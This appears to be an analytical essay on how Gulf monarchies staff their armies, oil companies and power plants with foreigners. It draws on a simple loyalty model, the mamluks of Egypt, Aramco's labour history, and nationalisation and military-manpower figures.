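*A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, a newer work by Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja, asks whether a ruler would hire a capable deputy at all if the deputy could try to become the ruler himself. Gehlbach explains that the answer depends partly on how much wealth comes with office. If that wealth is very great, the ruler must constantly worry that a deputy will try to seize it, and may do without one, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. More often, rulers choose someone moderately able, and only very competent rulers can risk appointing very competent deputies. Few offices bring more wealth than a Gulf throne, so a deputy who could never occupy it is especially valuable there, because he can be highly capable without being a rival.

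A foreign adviser may not be candid, however. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how repression makes a dictator safer in the short run but gives him more to lose later. With more at stake, he cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and makes worse decisions. The paper is about dictators in general rather than foreign staff, but an adviser whose residence depends on his employer's goodwill has an obvious reason to withhold bad news, however expert he is.

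### A worked example

The main considerations fit into two simple conditions. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose a guard earns a wage w if he stays loyal. If he betrays the ruler, he succeeds with probability p and gains B. Otherwise he fails and loses L. He betrays if

p × B − (1 − p) × L > w

| | Citizen officer | Foreign officer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, p | 0.4 | 0.4 |
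| Gain from success, B | 600 | 50 |
| Loss from failure, L | 200 | 200 |
| Wage, w | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value of betrayal | 120 | −100 |
| Decision | Betrays | Stays loyal |

A citizen who betrays the ruler might become ruler himself or a powerful minister, so success is worth 600 to him. If betrayal has a 40% chance of success and he loses 200 when it fails, its expected value is 0.4 × 600 − 0.6 × 200 = 120, which is more than his wage. The foreigner can't rule and could gain only 50, perhaps by looting or taking a bribe. The expected value of betrayal for him is 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 200 = −100, so he stays loyal.

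The ruler has other ways to keep the citizen loyal. Raising his wage to 120 would be enough. Splitting the forces, as Hertog describes, or putting foreign troops under the officer's command would also be enough if either cut his chance of success to 0.3. Betrayal would then be worth 0.3 × 600 − 0.7 × 200 = 40. A rich ruler can do all of this at once, which makes it hard to tell how much of a Gulf monarchy's safety comes from employing foreigners.

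The foreigner's loyalty depends on B staying low. With these numbers, he betrays the ruler if someone offers him more than 550. He could get that much without becoming ruler himself if a prince who expects to take the throne can pay him from the treasury. Foreigners have helped a ruler's relative take power before, as when British officers helped Qaboos overthrow his father in Oman in 1970.

The second condition applies when the job becomes dangerous. A foreigner stays only if

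w − d ≥ h

where d is the cost he puts on the danger and h is what he could earn at home. In peacetime d is zero. A foreigner who earns 100 and could earn 30 at home is 70 better off staying, so he has a good reason to behave. Now suppose war breaks out and he puts the danger at 80. Staying is worth only 20, less than the 30 he could earn at home, and he leaves. A citizen with the same wage and the same fear, but nowhere else to go, stays because 20 is better than nothing.

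Because the foreigner's life and family are elsewhere, he has no local following to lead in a coup, but he also has no home to defend and is more likely to flee from danger. The ruler could keep him by raising his wage to 110, but would have to pay more each time the danger grew.

High Gulf pay makes foreigners slower to leave when there is danger. Guevarra, the Filipino doctor in Dubai, earns about $135,000 a year more there than she would at home, so leaving would make financial sense only if avoiding the danger were worth more than that to her. An engineer with a good offer from Singapore would leave much sooner. Some citizens would leave too, especially rich ones with houses abroad.

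A ruler can also make it harder for foreigners to leave. Kuwait's exit-permit rule does this, whatever its purpose. Some noncitizens already have nowhere to go. Davidson mentions long-settled Palestinians in Kuwait who had no valid travel documents. Medieval sultans recruited soldiers who almost exactly fit what is, in theory, the ideal guard, someone who can neither rule nor leave, yet some of those soldiers took power.

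### The mamluks of Egypt

Mamluks were slave soldiers. Traders brought them as boys, mostly from outside the Muslim world, and their masters converted them to Islam, trained them for war and usually freed them afterwards. They arrived with no relatives or followers in the country they served, and most could not realistically go home.

In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, feared that the mamluks he had inherited would side with his rivals in Syria, so he built a new corps. He died in 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt, and his son Turanshah succeeded him. Turanshah began to promote his own followers over his father's, and in May 1250, soon after the crusaders' defeat, officers of his father's corps killed him. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517.

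The timing fits McMahon and Slantchev's model. The mamluks fought for the dynasty while the crusaders were a serious threat and turned on it once the danger had passed. Something similar happened ten years later, in 1260, when the mamluk sultan Qutuz defeated a Mongol army and another mamluk, Baybars, murdered him soon afterwards and took the throne. Two cases can't confirm the model, but they show that outsiders may also decide to turn on a ruler once a threat has passed, though rulers hoped only locals would.

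The officers of 1250 also had reason to fear for their positions, because they owed their privileges to one sultan and his successor resented them. In the worked example, the foreigner finds betrayal worth −100, so a wage of 100 easily keeps him loyal. But suppose he expects the new ruler to ruin or kill him even if he stays loyal, which makes loyalty worth −200. Betrayal is then the better choice, although he still gains only 50 if it succeeds. A guard who is easy to remove is therefore safe for the ruler only if removal isn't too terrible for the guard. A contract soldier who loses his post in the Gulf usually goes home to a lower wage, which is much better than fighting the government with a 60 percent chance of failure.

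Unlike Gulf contract soldiers, mamluks served for life, so they had to care who the next sultan would be. Contract soldiers can usually leave or wait for their contracts to end. Barany writes that they become citizens only in rare cases, after ten to fifteen years of distinguished service. Bahrain has granted citizenship more readily, and the soldiers it naturalises have more reason to care who governs the country. They may defend the monarchy more determinedly as a result, but the monarchy can't send them away as easily.

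Mamluks were also more cohesive than the Gulf's foreign soldiers. The men of a corps had grown up and trained together under one master, and their comrades took the place of families. Gulf governments recruit from many countries, including Pakistan, Jordan, Yemen, Sudan and Colombia, and most of these soldiers have little in common beyond their employer. But men from the same country often serve together. If a government filled a whole unit with one nationality and kept renewing the same men's contracts, it would recreate some of the mamluks' cohesion.

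Command is probably the main reason mamluks could seize power more easily than foreign soldiers in the Gulf can. Mamluks led other mamluks, and their senior officers controlled troops and revenue. Gulf rulers generally keep officer posts for citizens, and many of the most sensitive commands for their own families, so foreigners in the ranks have no troops to use in a coup. But this leaves the most dangerous positions with people who could plausibly rule. Qaboos of Oman deposed his father, the sultan, and in Qatar in 1995 the emir was also deposed by his son.

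Outsiders' positions can also become more secure over time without anyone planning it. Mamluk officers originally lived off land that the sultan granted in return for service and could take back. *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes 2018) shows that land gradually moved out of these temporary grants, which left the sultan with less to threaten his officers with. Gulf golden visas are a much weaker version of the same concession, because the state can still cancel them, but they exist for a similar reason. Useful people want security, and employers have to offer some to keep them.

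The mamluks' success did not bring stable government. Humphreys (2005), in *The Politics of the Mamluk Sultanate*, calls the sultanate "a truly Hobbesian world", in which politics was a struggle for power. Once some outsiders held the throne, others had no reason to think they couldn't take it too, so B in the worked example had risen for every senior mamluk.

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long rulers stayed in power in western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were of similar length in the eighth century, but European kings later began to last longer than Muslim sultans. Blaydes and Chaney attribute the difference to where the two groups of rulers got their soldiers.

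European kings after the fall of Rome couldn't afford foreign armies, as Blattman explains in a summary of Blaydes and Chaney's paper, so they relied on landed nobles, who could resist abuses of royal power. Over time this forced kings to accept limits and made property more secure. Sultans had better tax systems and could buy mamluks, so they had less need to bargain with local notables. Blaydes and Chaney argue that the limits on European kings also made their rule more stable, since nobles who could bargain with a king had less reason to overthrow him.

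The comparison covers two huge regions that differed in religion, inheritance and much else, so it can't show that slave soldiers alone shortened sultans' reigns. It does suggest that a ruler who hires outsiders to avoid depending on local elites also gives those elites less reason to protect him. Oil has put Gulf rulers in the sultans' position rather than the European kings', because they can afford to hire abroad. But they also spend heavily on their citizens and share power with large ruling families, which gives many local people a stake in the monarchy. Davidson warned that governments carrying out mass deportations in 2013 to make jobs for citizens risked losing the political benefits that the foreigners had brought.

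For technical staff, the mamluk precedent matters less than the second condition in the worked example. A foreign engineer at a power station commands no troops and has no route to the throne. But employers in other countries want his skills, so the ruler has more reason to worry that he will leave than that he will rebel.

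## Who runs the oil fields, power plants and water supply?

If foreign engineers are more likely to leave than to rebel, a ruler has good reason to train citizens for the jobs that keep oil and electricity flowing. But citizens in those jobs can strike, and he can't deport them. The oil industry is the best place to see how Gulf rulers have handled this tradeoff, because it funds most of their governments' spending and its companies publish what share of their staff are citizens.

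### Aramco's ranked workforce

American companies built the Saudi oil industry. A subsidiary of Standard Oil of California, later renamed the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco), opened its first drilling camp at Dhahran in 1934. The company had fewer than 150 employees in 1935 and 3,641 in 1939, as Thiollet recounts in *Managing migrant labour in the Gulf* (2016). The Kuwait Oil Company grew even faster, from 266 employees in 1945 to 12,705 at the end of 1949.

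The agreements that let these companies drill required them to favour local workers. Pearl fishing was in decline, and local sheikhs wanted jobs for their followers, so oil jobs were a way to win support from the start. But few local people had the training for skilled work. In the states under British protection, managers and engineers came from Britain or America, clerks and skilled tradesmen mostly from India, and labourers from the local population or neighbouring Arab countries.

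Aramco had no British imperial ties to draw on, so it hired Italians from Eritrea alongside its Americans. In 1945 the Italians went on strike over terrible housing at Ras Tanura. The strike and the cost of Italian labour led the company to look for Arab workers instead, and by 1949 it had recruitment offices in Khartoum, Aden and Beirut. The company could thus respond to a strike by foreign workers by recruiting in another country.

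Housing followed the same ranking. Americans at Dhahran had bungalows, shops and cinemas. Saudi employees, usually young men living without their families, lived next to them in dormitories, bunkhouses and even shanty towns. In *America's Kingdom*, Vitalis calls this a Jim Crow system, after the laws that segregated Black Americans in the US South.

### The strikes of 1953 and 1956

In 1953 a committee of Saudi employees at Aramco petitioned for better pay and conditions. The government arrested its leaders, and in October most of the company's Saudi workers walked out. Aramco later raised pay and improved conditions. Workers protested again in 1956, when King Saud visited Dhahran, and another strike followed. The government made more arrests, and a royal decree banned strikes.

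Historians disagree with the company about why life improved for Saudi employees. Frank Jungers, a former Aramco president, credited the company's "far sighted policies". Vitalis describes decades of struggle over housing, wages and rights, according to a review in Executive Magazine. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a company might build better houses either to keep its trained staff or to avoid another strike. Aramco was already helping Saudi employees buy homes by 1953.

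Officials often blamed labour unrest on "foreign agitators". Thiollet thinks rulers and oil companies exaggerated the role of foreigners to discredit local complaints. But Palestinian union leaders and other Arab activists were prominent in Gulf labour movements in the 1950s and 1960s, alongside local people who had studied in Beirut or Cairo.

Aramco's history is some evidence against the theory that rulers prefer staff they can easily remove. The strikers of 1953 and 1956 were mostly Saudis, so a monarchy concerned mainly with political safety had a strong reason to replace them with foreigners. Instead, Saudis gained more control of the company over the following decades. The Saudi government bought Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980, and in 1984 Ali al-Naimi, a Saudi who had joined as an office boy, became its president.

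### From Arab to Asian workers

The governments did change which foreigners they hired. In *Monarchy, migration and hegemony in the Arabian Peninsula* (2010), Chalcraft argues that Arab migrants were part of a serious challenge to the Gulf monarchies in the 1950s and 1960s. Palestinians, Egyptians and Yemenis brought republican and pan-Arab ideas and found allies among merchants, workers, army officers and a few dissident princes. Between 1952 and 1969 the kings of Egypt, Iraq and Libya and the imam of Yemen all lost their thrones, so the Gulf rulers had reason to be afraid. In *Migration and Popular Protest in the Arabian Peninsula and the Gulf* (2011), Chalcraft disputes the conventional view that migrants mainly weakened local protest movements.

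He argues that from the 1970s migration supported the monarchies instead. Poorer Arab states came to depend on the money their workers sent home, and pan-Arab and left-wing movements declined. Segregation also cut migrants off from local allies. Migrants still protested, but about pay and conditions.

In Kuwait, the Arab share of foreign workers fell from 69 percent in 1975 to less than 40 percent in 2007, according to Winckler's *Changing nationality composition of the GCC foreign labor*. In Saudi Arabia, the Arab share of all foreigners fell from more than 90 percent in 1975 to 37 percent in 1992.

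Winckler gives economic and political reasons. Asian workers were much cheaper and easier to lay off, and they usually came without their families, so they used fewer subsidised goods. Arabic had been essential for setting up ministries, courts and schools, but construction workers didn't need it. Asian construction companies also won many of the big contracts and brought their own workers.

Rulers also had political reasons to prefer Asian workers to Arab ones. Arab foreigners had led strikes, and rulers feared that Arabs would spread republican ideas. After the Iranian revolution and the armed seizure of Mecca's Grand Mosque, both in 1979, they also feared radical Islamism. Choucri wrote in *Asians in the Arab world* (1983) that Asians seemed more likely to be "passive observers" of politics and could remain without rights. An Arab worker might compare his treatment with that of a citizen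 who shared his language and religion, but an Indian or Korean worker had less basis for claiming to belong.

Wages and contracting probably explain more of the shift from Arab to Asian workers on building sites than politics does. Oman's foreign workers were mostly Asian from the start of its oil era because of its old ties with India, so a Gulf state could end up with an Asian workforce without first fearing Arabs. Hiring in schools is also hard to explain by fear alone. Gulf officials worried early about the influence of Egyptian and Iraqi teachers, yet they kept hiring Arab teachers because lessons were in Arabic. Citizens gradually replaced many of them.

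Politics explains the sudden changes better than wages do. In 1991 the Kuwaiti and Saudi governments turned against Palestinians and Yemenis because of their leaders' positions on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the number of Egyptians and some other Arabs in Saudi Arabia and the UAE fell noticeably, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute, a research centre in Washington. Rulers seem to have let employers look for cheap labour in ordinary years and stepped in when they saw a nationality as dangerous.

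### Who works for the oil companies now

Citizens make up a far larger share of staff at the state oil companies than in the rest of the economy. Aramco's own workforce was 90.9 percent Saudi in 2025 (Aramco, *Sustainability Report 2025*). The chief executive of the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation (KPC) said in early 2025 that Kuwaitis were 91 percent of staff at the corporation and its subsidiaries (Kuwait Times, *KPC empowering Kuwaitis*). At ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, the Emirati share was 62.8 percent in 2025 (ADNOC, *Diversity, equity and inclusion*). Qatar's figure is much lower, at 29.3 percent in October 2025, but it covers only the state group's liquefied natural gas company (QatarEnergy LNG, *The Pioneer*, 2025).

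| Company | Citizens among its employees | Citizens in the country's population | Source for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 90.9% (2025) | 55.6% | Aramco |
| KPC and subsidiaries, Kuwait | 91% (early 2025) | 32.1% | Kuwait Times |
| ADNOC, UAE | 62.8% (2025) | about 13% | ADNOC |
| QatarEnergy LNG | 29.3% (October 2025) | about 12% | QatarEnergy LNG |

Even in Qatar, citizens' share of the gas company's workforce is more than twice their share of the population. The gap between these companies and the private sector is even larger, where citizens make up only about 4 percent of workers in Kuwait and 20 percent in Saudi Arabia.

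The Kuwaiti companies have few foreigners left on their own payrolls. Zawya's *KPC CEO advocates for full Kuwaitization of oil sector* lists 767 Kuwaitis among KPC's 768 direct employees and 5,027 among the 5,126 at the national refining company. Most of the remaining foreigners work at the Kuwait Oil Company, which runs the oil fields. About 87 percent of its 11,713 workers are Kuwaiti, leaving roughly 1,500 foreigners. Some of the foreigners in the state oil sector are engineers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *All Measures Will Be Taken to 'Kuwaitize' Oil Sector, Says Minister* reports that a Kuwaiti member of parliament once asked the oil minister why KPC kept renewing their contracts.

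Citizens also take technical jobs. Kuwait Oil Company recently sought to recruit graduates in geology and petroleum engineering and people with technical diplomas, according to Arab Times' *Kuwaiti workforce in KOC now reaches 87%* (2025). Kuwait Petroleum Corporation wants citizens to be more than 95 percent of its staff by 2028.

ADNOC's figures also show where its foreign employees come from. Of its 42,515 employees in 2025, 66.1 percent came from the Middle East and North Africa, a group that presumably includes the Emiratis. If so, Arabs and others from the rest of the region made up only about 3 percent of the workforce. Another 29.2 percent came from South Asia, East Asia and the Pacific, which means that these regions supplied nearly four in five of ADNOC's foreign employees. Western countries, Latin America, eastern Europe and Central Asia together supplied 3.5 percent of the workforce.

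Qatar is the exception to the upward trend. QatarEnergy LNG's *Sustainability Report 2023* (2024) put the share of Qataris at 32 percent and repeated a target of 50 percent by 2030. By October 2025 the share had fallen, and the company's target for that year was only 29 percent. Qatar has few citizens to recruit from, and its gas industry is undergoing a major expansion.

These percentages cover whole companies, so they can't be used to identify which workers would be hardest to replace. A company whose staff are 90 percent nationals could still rely on a few foreign specialists to restart a plant after a failure. ADNOC's gas subsidiary was 63.8 percent Emirati at the end of 2025, and it now has annual targets for Emiratis in "critical roles", as Reddy reports in *ADNOC Gas achieves Emiratisation rate of 63.8%* (2026). The separate targets suggest that managers don't consider the overall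 percentage a sufficient measure.

### The contractors

Contractors do much of the work in an oil field, including drilling wells, building pipelines and maintaining equipment. Their staff don't appear in the headline figures. For 2025, Aramco reports a Saudization rate of 55.7 percent on service contracts and 29.6 percent on construction contracts. Both rates were slightly lower than in 2023, while the Saudi share of Aramco's own staff rose.

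Kuwait has a wider gap. Its oil contractors employed 5,236 Kuwaitis in the first quarter of 2025, down from 5,482 a year earlier, according to Arab Times' *Number of Kuwaitis in contractor oil jobs declines* (2025). The Kuwaiti share fell from 23 to 20 percent, although Kuwait Petroleum Corporation requires 30 percent.

Kuwaitis make up only roughly half of the combined workforce of the state oil companies and their contractors. If 5,236 Kuwaitis are 20 percent of the workers on these contracts, the contractors have about 26,000 workers, around 21,000 of them foreign. The US government's International Trade Administration counted about 21,400 Kuwaitis in the state oil companies in fiscal year 2021, or 87.7 percent of the staff, which implies about 3,000 foreigners. Contractors therefore employ around seven foreigners for every one the state companies employ. These figures are approximate,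 partly because the two counts are several years apart.

Kuwaitis have good reasons to avoid working for contractors. The jobs lack the benefits that state oil companies offer, and some drilling companies have owed staff money for up to ten years. KPC has been considering a plan to double the quota to 60 percent and make contractors pay salaries on time and provide health insurance. Unless the jobs improve, contractors would probably miss the higher quota too.

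Contractors also help the state avoid the politics of layoffs. KPC has said it will hold private oil companies accountable if they lay off Kuwaitis, who can take their complaints to the corporation. When a drilling contract ends, the contractor can send its foreign workers home much more quietly.

### Power, water and the Barakah nuclear plant

Power and water plants can matter even more than oil fields in an emergency. A country can live on its savings during a month without oil exports, but Gulf cities get most of their drinking water from desalination, and many have limited water reserves.

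There is less evidence on who works in power and water plants than on who works in oil. Private companies, often with foreign shareholders, run many of the newer plants under long contracts to supply a state buyer. The control room operators the state depends on every hour may therefore be private employees. Gas turbine manufacturers also commonly send their own specialists for major repairs, so a plant with citizens on every shift could still need foreigners to fix a damaged turbine.

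The workforce in Saudi Arabia's operation and maintenance sector was 34 percent Saudi, according to Arab News' *Saudi workforce surges with 34% Saudization in operation and maintenance sector*. The figure is not specific to power and water plants, but it is much closer to the rates on Aramco's construction contracts than to the rate among Aramco's own employees.

The UAE's Barakah nuclear plant is the hardest of these plants to staff. Its four South Korean-designed reactors produce about a quarter of the country's electricity. The plant's operator, Nawah, is a joint venture between the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company and the Korea Electric Power Corporation. Emiratis have trained as reactor operators, some in South Korea, and work alongside experienced foreigners. Korean companies have also supplied operating and maintenance support.

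The UAE's nuclear regulator must certify reactor operators, which limits how easily the government can replace them. The government could cancel a foreign operator's residence permit in a day, but it would need another certified operator to take over. The first reactor was originally due to start in 2017 and only started in 2020, partly because its operators needed more time to become proficient, even though Abu Dhabi could afford almost any salary.

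### Quotas and training

Gulf governments try to replace foreign workers with citizens mainly through quotas and training. The best-known quota system is Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat, which started in 2011. It sets quotas of Saudi employees for private companies based on their industry and size, and grades each company on how well it meets its quota. A company with a poor grade can't get new work visas and can have trouble renewing the permits of its existing foreign staff. The sponsorship system, which makes foreigners easy to remove, therefore also helps the government push employers to hire citizens.

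Quotas can be expensive for companies. The economist Jennifer Peck estimated that Nitaqat's early phase created about 63,000 jobs for Saudis but reduced total private employment by 418,000 and caused about 11,000 companies to close. Construction companies and shops need cheap foreign labour to survive, so a quota may put them out of business. An oil company with large profits can pay citizens enough to stay.

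The UAE requires private companies with at least 50 employees to raise the Emirati share of their skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, reaching 10 percent by the end of 2026. Companies pay for each post they fail to fill. Some have put Emiratis on the payroll without giving them real work, and the authorities fine companies that do this. These fake jobs raise the reported share of Emiratis without reducing the country's dependence on foreign workers.

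ADNOC's in-country value programme also favours suppliers that spend money in the UAE. By the company's count, the programme has created 23,000 private-sector jobs for Emiratis since 2018. It added 4,500 in 2025, down from 7,000 the year before. ADNOC's *Sustainability Report 2025* sets a target of 25,000 new private-sector jobs for Emiratis by 2028.

Training a technician costs much more than helping someone into an ordinary job. In the first quarter of 2025, Saudi Arabia's Human Resources Development Fund helped 143,000 people into private-sector jobs and spent 1.83 billion riyals (about $488 million) on training and other support (Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development, 2025). That is about $3,400 per person. In industry and mining, the fund signed training agreements worth more than 1 billion riyals for about 9,400 people (Human Resources Development Fund, *Employment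 of 151,000 Citizens in the Industry and Mining Sector*, 2025). That is at least $28,000 per person, around eight times as much.

Aramco has paid for this kind of training for decades. Its national training centres had produced 57,943 graduates by 2023, according to Aramco's *Safe operations and people development*. Few other employers in the region have had the money or time to do the same. Across the GCC, noncitizen employment has recently grown about twice as fast as citizen employment.

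### Shortage or political preference?

The oil companies mostly aren't full of foreigners, which suggests that rulers don't mainly want removable people in the jobs they depend on most. The companies with the lowest shares of citizens are in the countries with the fewest citizens to recruit, so a shortage of citizens seems a better explanation for hiring foreigners. The Middle East Institute's *Labor Migration in the GCC States* supports this explanation, describing foreigners as the quick solution to the labour shortage that followed the 1973 oil boom.

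A high share of citizens in the oil companies may not mean that the ruler trusts them with the oil supply. He may be giving them attractive jobs to keep their support, and accepting the risk that comes with it. Oil jobs have served this purpose since the 1930s, when sheikhs wanted work for their followers. This explanation also fits the way Kuwaitis avoid working for contractors but want jobs at KPC.

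In April 2016 Kuwaiti oil workers went on strike for three days over planned changes to their pay, and the country's oil production fell by more than half. Even so, the government kept replacing foreign workers with Kuwaitis. A ruler who cared most about being able to remove workers would have responded to the strike by hiring more foreigners.

Politics has more influence on which foreigners get in and who holds the top jobs. The shift away from Arab workers and the small number of non-Emirati Arabs at ADNOC fit a preference for people with few ties to local politics, though wages could have produced much the same result. For the top jobs, rulers often rely on citizens and sometimes on relatives. In 2025 members of the ruling families ran both KPC and QatarEnergy LNG, and Emiratis held about 64 percent of ADNOC's senior posts. In Qatar News Agency's *Qatarization is Key Strategic Goal for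 Energy Sector*, Qatar's energy minister said the point of hiring nationals was to have people who can "lead our companies now, and in the future".

A shortage of citizens to do the work therefore explains most foreign staffing in oil better than a preference for workers who are easy to remove. A government that has to hire abroad still benefits from being able to remove those workers, particularly when it wants to cut costs or get rid of a troublesome employee. But Kuwait can't easily deport the roughly 21,000 foreigners who work for its oil contractors, because it would have to fill jobs that its own citizens have been leaving.

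## How many foreigners serve in Gulf security forces, and in which posts?

Gulf armies, unlike Gulf oil companies, don't publish how many of their personnel are citizens. Barany found no public data on the number of contract soldiers in the region, so he relied on what academics, officers, politicians and security experts told him. His estimates cover more of the region than anyone else's, though his sources sometimes disagreed.

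| State | Foreign share | Who the figure covers | Nationalities Barany mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | up to 85% | everyone except officers and conscripts | Pakistani, Sudanese, Somali, Colombian |
| UAE | at least 70% | enlisted men, counting only Omanis and Yemenis | Omani, Yemeni, Colombian |
| Kuwait | 25–50% | regular armed forces in 2016, including stateless residents | Saudi, Bangladeshi |
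| Kuwait, other experts | about 80% | rank and file | |
| Bahrain | 64% | National Security Agency staff in 2009 | Pakistani |
| Saudi Arabia | no figure, but lower than in most of the others | | Pakistani, Yemeni |
| Oman | no figure, but the fewest of all | | |

The rows measure different groups, so they can't show whether Qatar depends on foreigners more than Bahrain does.

### Qatar and the UAE

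Defence Turkey, a trade magazine, applies the 85 percent figure to all of Qatar's armed forces, but Barany's figure excludes officers and conscripts. If those two groups made up 30 percent of the force, 85 percent of the rest would be only about 60 percent of the total.

The number of Somalis is also doubtful. Barany writes that Qatar recruited 6,000 Somali soldiers in 2016, and Defence Turkey attributes the figure to a Somali news site. Military Periscope's *Qatar* puts the country's active force at about 15,000. Six thousand Somalis would make up two-fifths of that force, unless many of them joined the police or another security service.

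Qatar also borrows soldiers. Pakistan sent more than 4,500 infantry to help secure the 2022 World Cup (Ghaedi, 2022, *Qatar banks on Pakistani troops for World Cup 2022 security*). Loans on this scale are unusual. Barany estimates that more than 99 percent of foreign soldiers in the Gulf are contract soldiers. Seconded officers, who are lent to a Gulf state while still serving in a foreign force, are rare; the UAE, for example, had five from Britain in 2015.

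A high foreign share is plausible in the UAE because its forces are large relative to its citizen population. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) put them at about 63,000 active personnel, and the country has 1.2 million citizens. If all of the personnel were Emirati, about one in 19 citizens of all ages would be serving. Omanis have filled much of the gap, making up at least 60 percent of the UAE's military personnel as late as the 1990s.

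Omanis serve in every other Gulf force, though Barany thinks the number of Gulf nationals in one another's armies is too uncertain to estimate. These Omanis fit poorly with the theory that rulers want soldiers who have nothing in common with the population. An Omani in Abu Dhabi is a noncitizen the state can send home, but he shares a language with the Emiratis around him and comes from just across the border.

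### Kuwait's stateless soldiers

Barany's two figures for Kuwait may be closer than they look, because one covers the regular armed forces and the other only the rank and file. If the rank and file made up 60 percent of the regular forces and every officer was Kuwaiti, a rank and file that was 80 percent foreign would make the regular forces 48 percent foreign.

A bigger problem is that the lower range includes the bidun, stateless residents whose nomadic ancestors did not apply for citizenship. They number more than 100,000 and were the backbone of the army and police after independence, according to The New Arab's *Kuwait soldier shortage sees 'stateless' called up for duty* (2017). In 2017 the defence ministry, short of troops, let some of their sons enlist if the father had served for 30 years or had died or gone missing in action.

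Parliament went further in a vote that Ibrahim (2019), in *Kuwait increases diversity in its armed forces*, dates to March 2018. The New Arab reported that the law gave Kuwaitis first priority in recruitment, followed by the sons of Kuwaiti women. Noncitizens whose families appeared in the 1965 census or could prove earlier roots in the country came next, followed by the sons of noncitizen soldiers.

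A bidun soldier has relatives in Kuwait and usually no other country that would take him. The government can dismiss him, but it can't deport him as easily as it could a Bangladeshi. Counting bidun as foreigners therefore overstates how many of its soldiers Kuwait could easily deport. The Saudis in Kuwait's army are foreigners in the ordinary sense, but some applied for Kuwaiti citizenship as soon as the rules allowed.

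### Bahrain's leaked lists

The Bahrain Center for Human Rights (2009), an advocacy group, said it had obtained a list of more than 1,000 employees of the National Security Agency, Bahrain's main intelligence service. According to the group, 64 percent of those listed were noncitizens, mostly of Asian nationalities, while the king's relatives held the highest posts.

According to the same statement, the paramilitary Special Security Forces had more than 20,000 men, 90 percent of them non-Bahraini. That is very hard to accept. ADHRB's *Sectarian Discrimination and Extremism in Bahrain's Security Forces* (2017) cites a 2006 estimate of little more than 21,000 people in all of Bahrain's security services. It also cites an Al Jazeera report that 2,500 Pakistani recruits in 2011 increased the riot police and National Guard by half, which implies that the two together had only about 5,000 men before.

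ADHRB's other figures vary in quality. A pro-government news outlet reported in early 2011 that about 40 percent of Interior Ministry employees were foreign nationals, which is fairly good evidence because the outlet had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Pakistanis were about a third of the police. A leaked list named 499 Jordanian police officers on the ministry's payroll in 2014. ADHRB offers only an educated guess that up to half of the Bahrain Defence Force, the regular military, are foreign-born Sunnis. The foreign-born include men who have become citizens, as many of Bahrain's recruits have.

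Published figures can differ even for a single event. Barany writes that Bahrain deported 180 Pakistani soldiers in 2013, while Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East, gives the number as 450.

### Saudi Arabia and Oman

Saudi Arabia has many more citizens to recruit from, but it has still hired abroad. Tens of thousands of Pakistanis served there in the late 1980s, in jobs ranging from menial work to technical assistance. Barany cites one expert's claim that contract soldiers, including local Yemenis, made up almost all the Saudi ground forces in Yemen. If that is right, the foreign share was far higher at the front than in the Saudi military as a whole.

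Oman's low number depends partly on who has citizenship. Many of its soldiers have Balochi ancestry, and many Omanis from East Africa joined in the 1970s and 1980s, but all of them are citizens. A soldier from Pakistan's Balochistan province who serves in Bahrain may have a similar background but counts as a foreigner.

### Which jobs foreigners do

The army has the highest ratio of foreigners of any service. Few of them rise above the lowest ranks, and many of those who become noncommissioned officers are highly trained Jordanians. Kuwait has a brigade of Bangladeshis that does only support work, such as logistics and maintenance. In Qatar, Kuwait and the UAE, foreigners do almost all the low-prestige jobs, including cooking, cleaning and guarding gates. Bangladeshis went with the UAE's forces to Yemen to put up tents and carry water.

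A foreign cook on a military contract counts towards the foreign share as much as a foreign rifleman does, so an army could have a largely foreign rank and file and still keep citizens in charge of its most important weapons. No public breakdown by post shows how far this is true of Gulf armies.

Bahrain also ranks its security personnel by citizenship. Pakistani members of its security services told the researcher K. T. Abdulhameed in 2012 that native Bahrainis were the officers, naturalised Bahrainis ranked below them and foreign recruits were at the bottom. ADHRB, which cites these interviews, says foreign recruits in effect have to be naturalised to be promoted. Those who are promoted are therefore harder to deport, because they have become citizens.

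Bahrain, unlike Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, lets foreigners into its National Guard, and some of the former Pakistani soldiers it recruited in 2011 joined the Guard. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia also have more reason than Bahrain to trust the citizens they recruit. Barany (2020), in *The Formative Moments That Shaped the Gulf Arab Militaries*, explains that the Saudi National Guard protects the ruling family and draws mainly on allied tribes from Najd, the Saudi interior.

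### Western officers in the UAE

A few foreigners have held much more senior posts, especially in the UAE. Yates's 2026 history, *Western Military Expatriates in the Armed Forces of the UAE*, describes Westerners who commanded major formations, served as high-ranking staff officers and flew front-line aircraft. More than 5,000 expatriates have worked with the Emirati military since 1965, according to *How western veterans helped the UAE* (Bardsley, 2026).

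That total covers almost six decades, and far fewer served at any one time. Small Wars Journal's review *Western Military Expatriates in the Armed Forces of the UAE* (2026) gives Yates's counts. The number of Westerners peaked at roughly 1,300 by the early 2010s and was 940 at the end of 2024. They came from 28 countries and made up 2 percent of military manpower in 2015. Each cost the UAE about $230,000 in pay and benefits in 2024. With overheads and contractors' margins, the cost was nearer $300,000 each, or about $282 million a year in total.

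These are the most recent and precise figures for any group of foreigners in a Gulf force, but they leave out the thousands of Omanis, Jordanians and Egyptians who serve alongside the Westerners. Yates had testimony from more than 130 expatriates, diplomats and defence attachés. He had no access to the armed forces' archive, and he gave up on interviewing former Emirati officers because of language and cultural barriers. His evidence about how much influence Westerners had therefore comes mostly from Westerners.

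Even so, foreigners with senior titles may have had less control than their titles implied. The book describes a 1973 exercise, designed by a British brigadier, that required an infantry regiment to dig defensive positions in open desert, where an enemy could drive around them. Yates found that Emiratis often agreed to unsuitable foreign ideas and then quietly avoided carrying them out, which prevented much of the damage.

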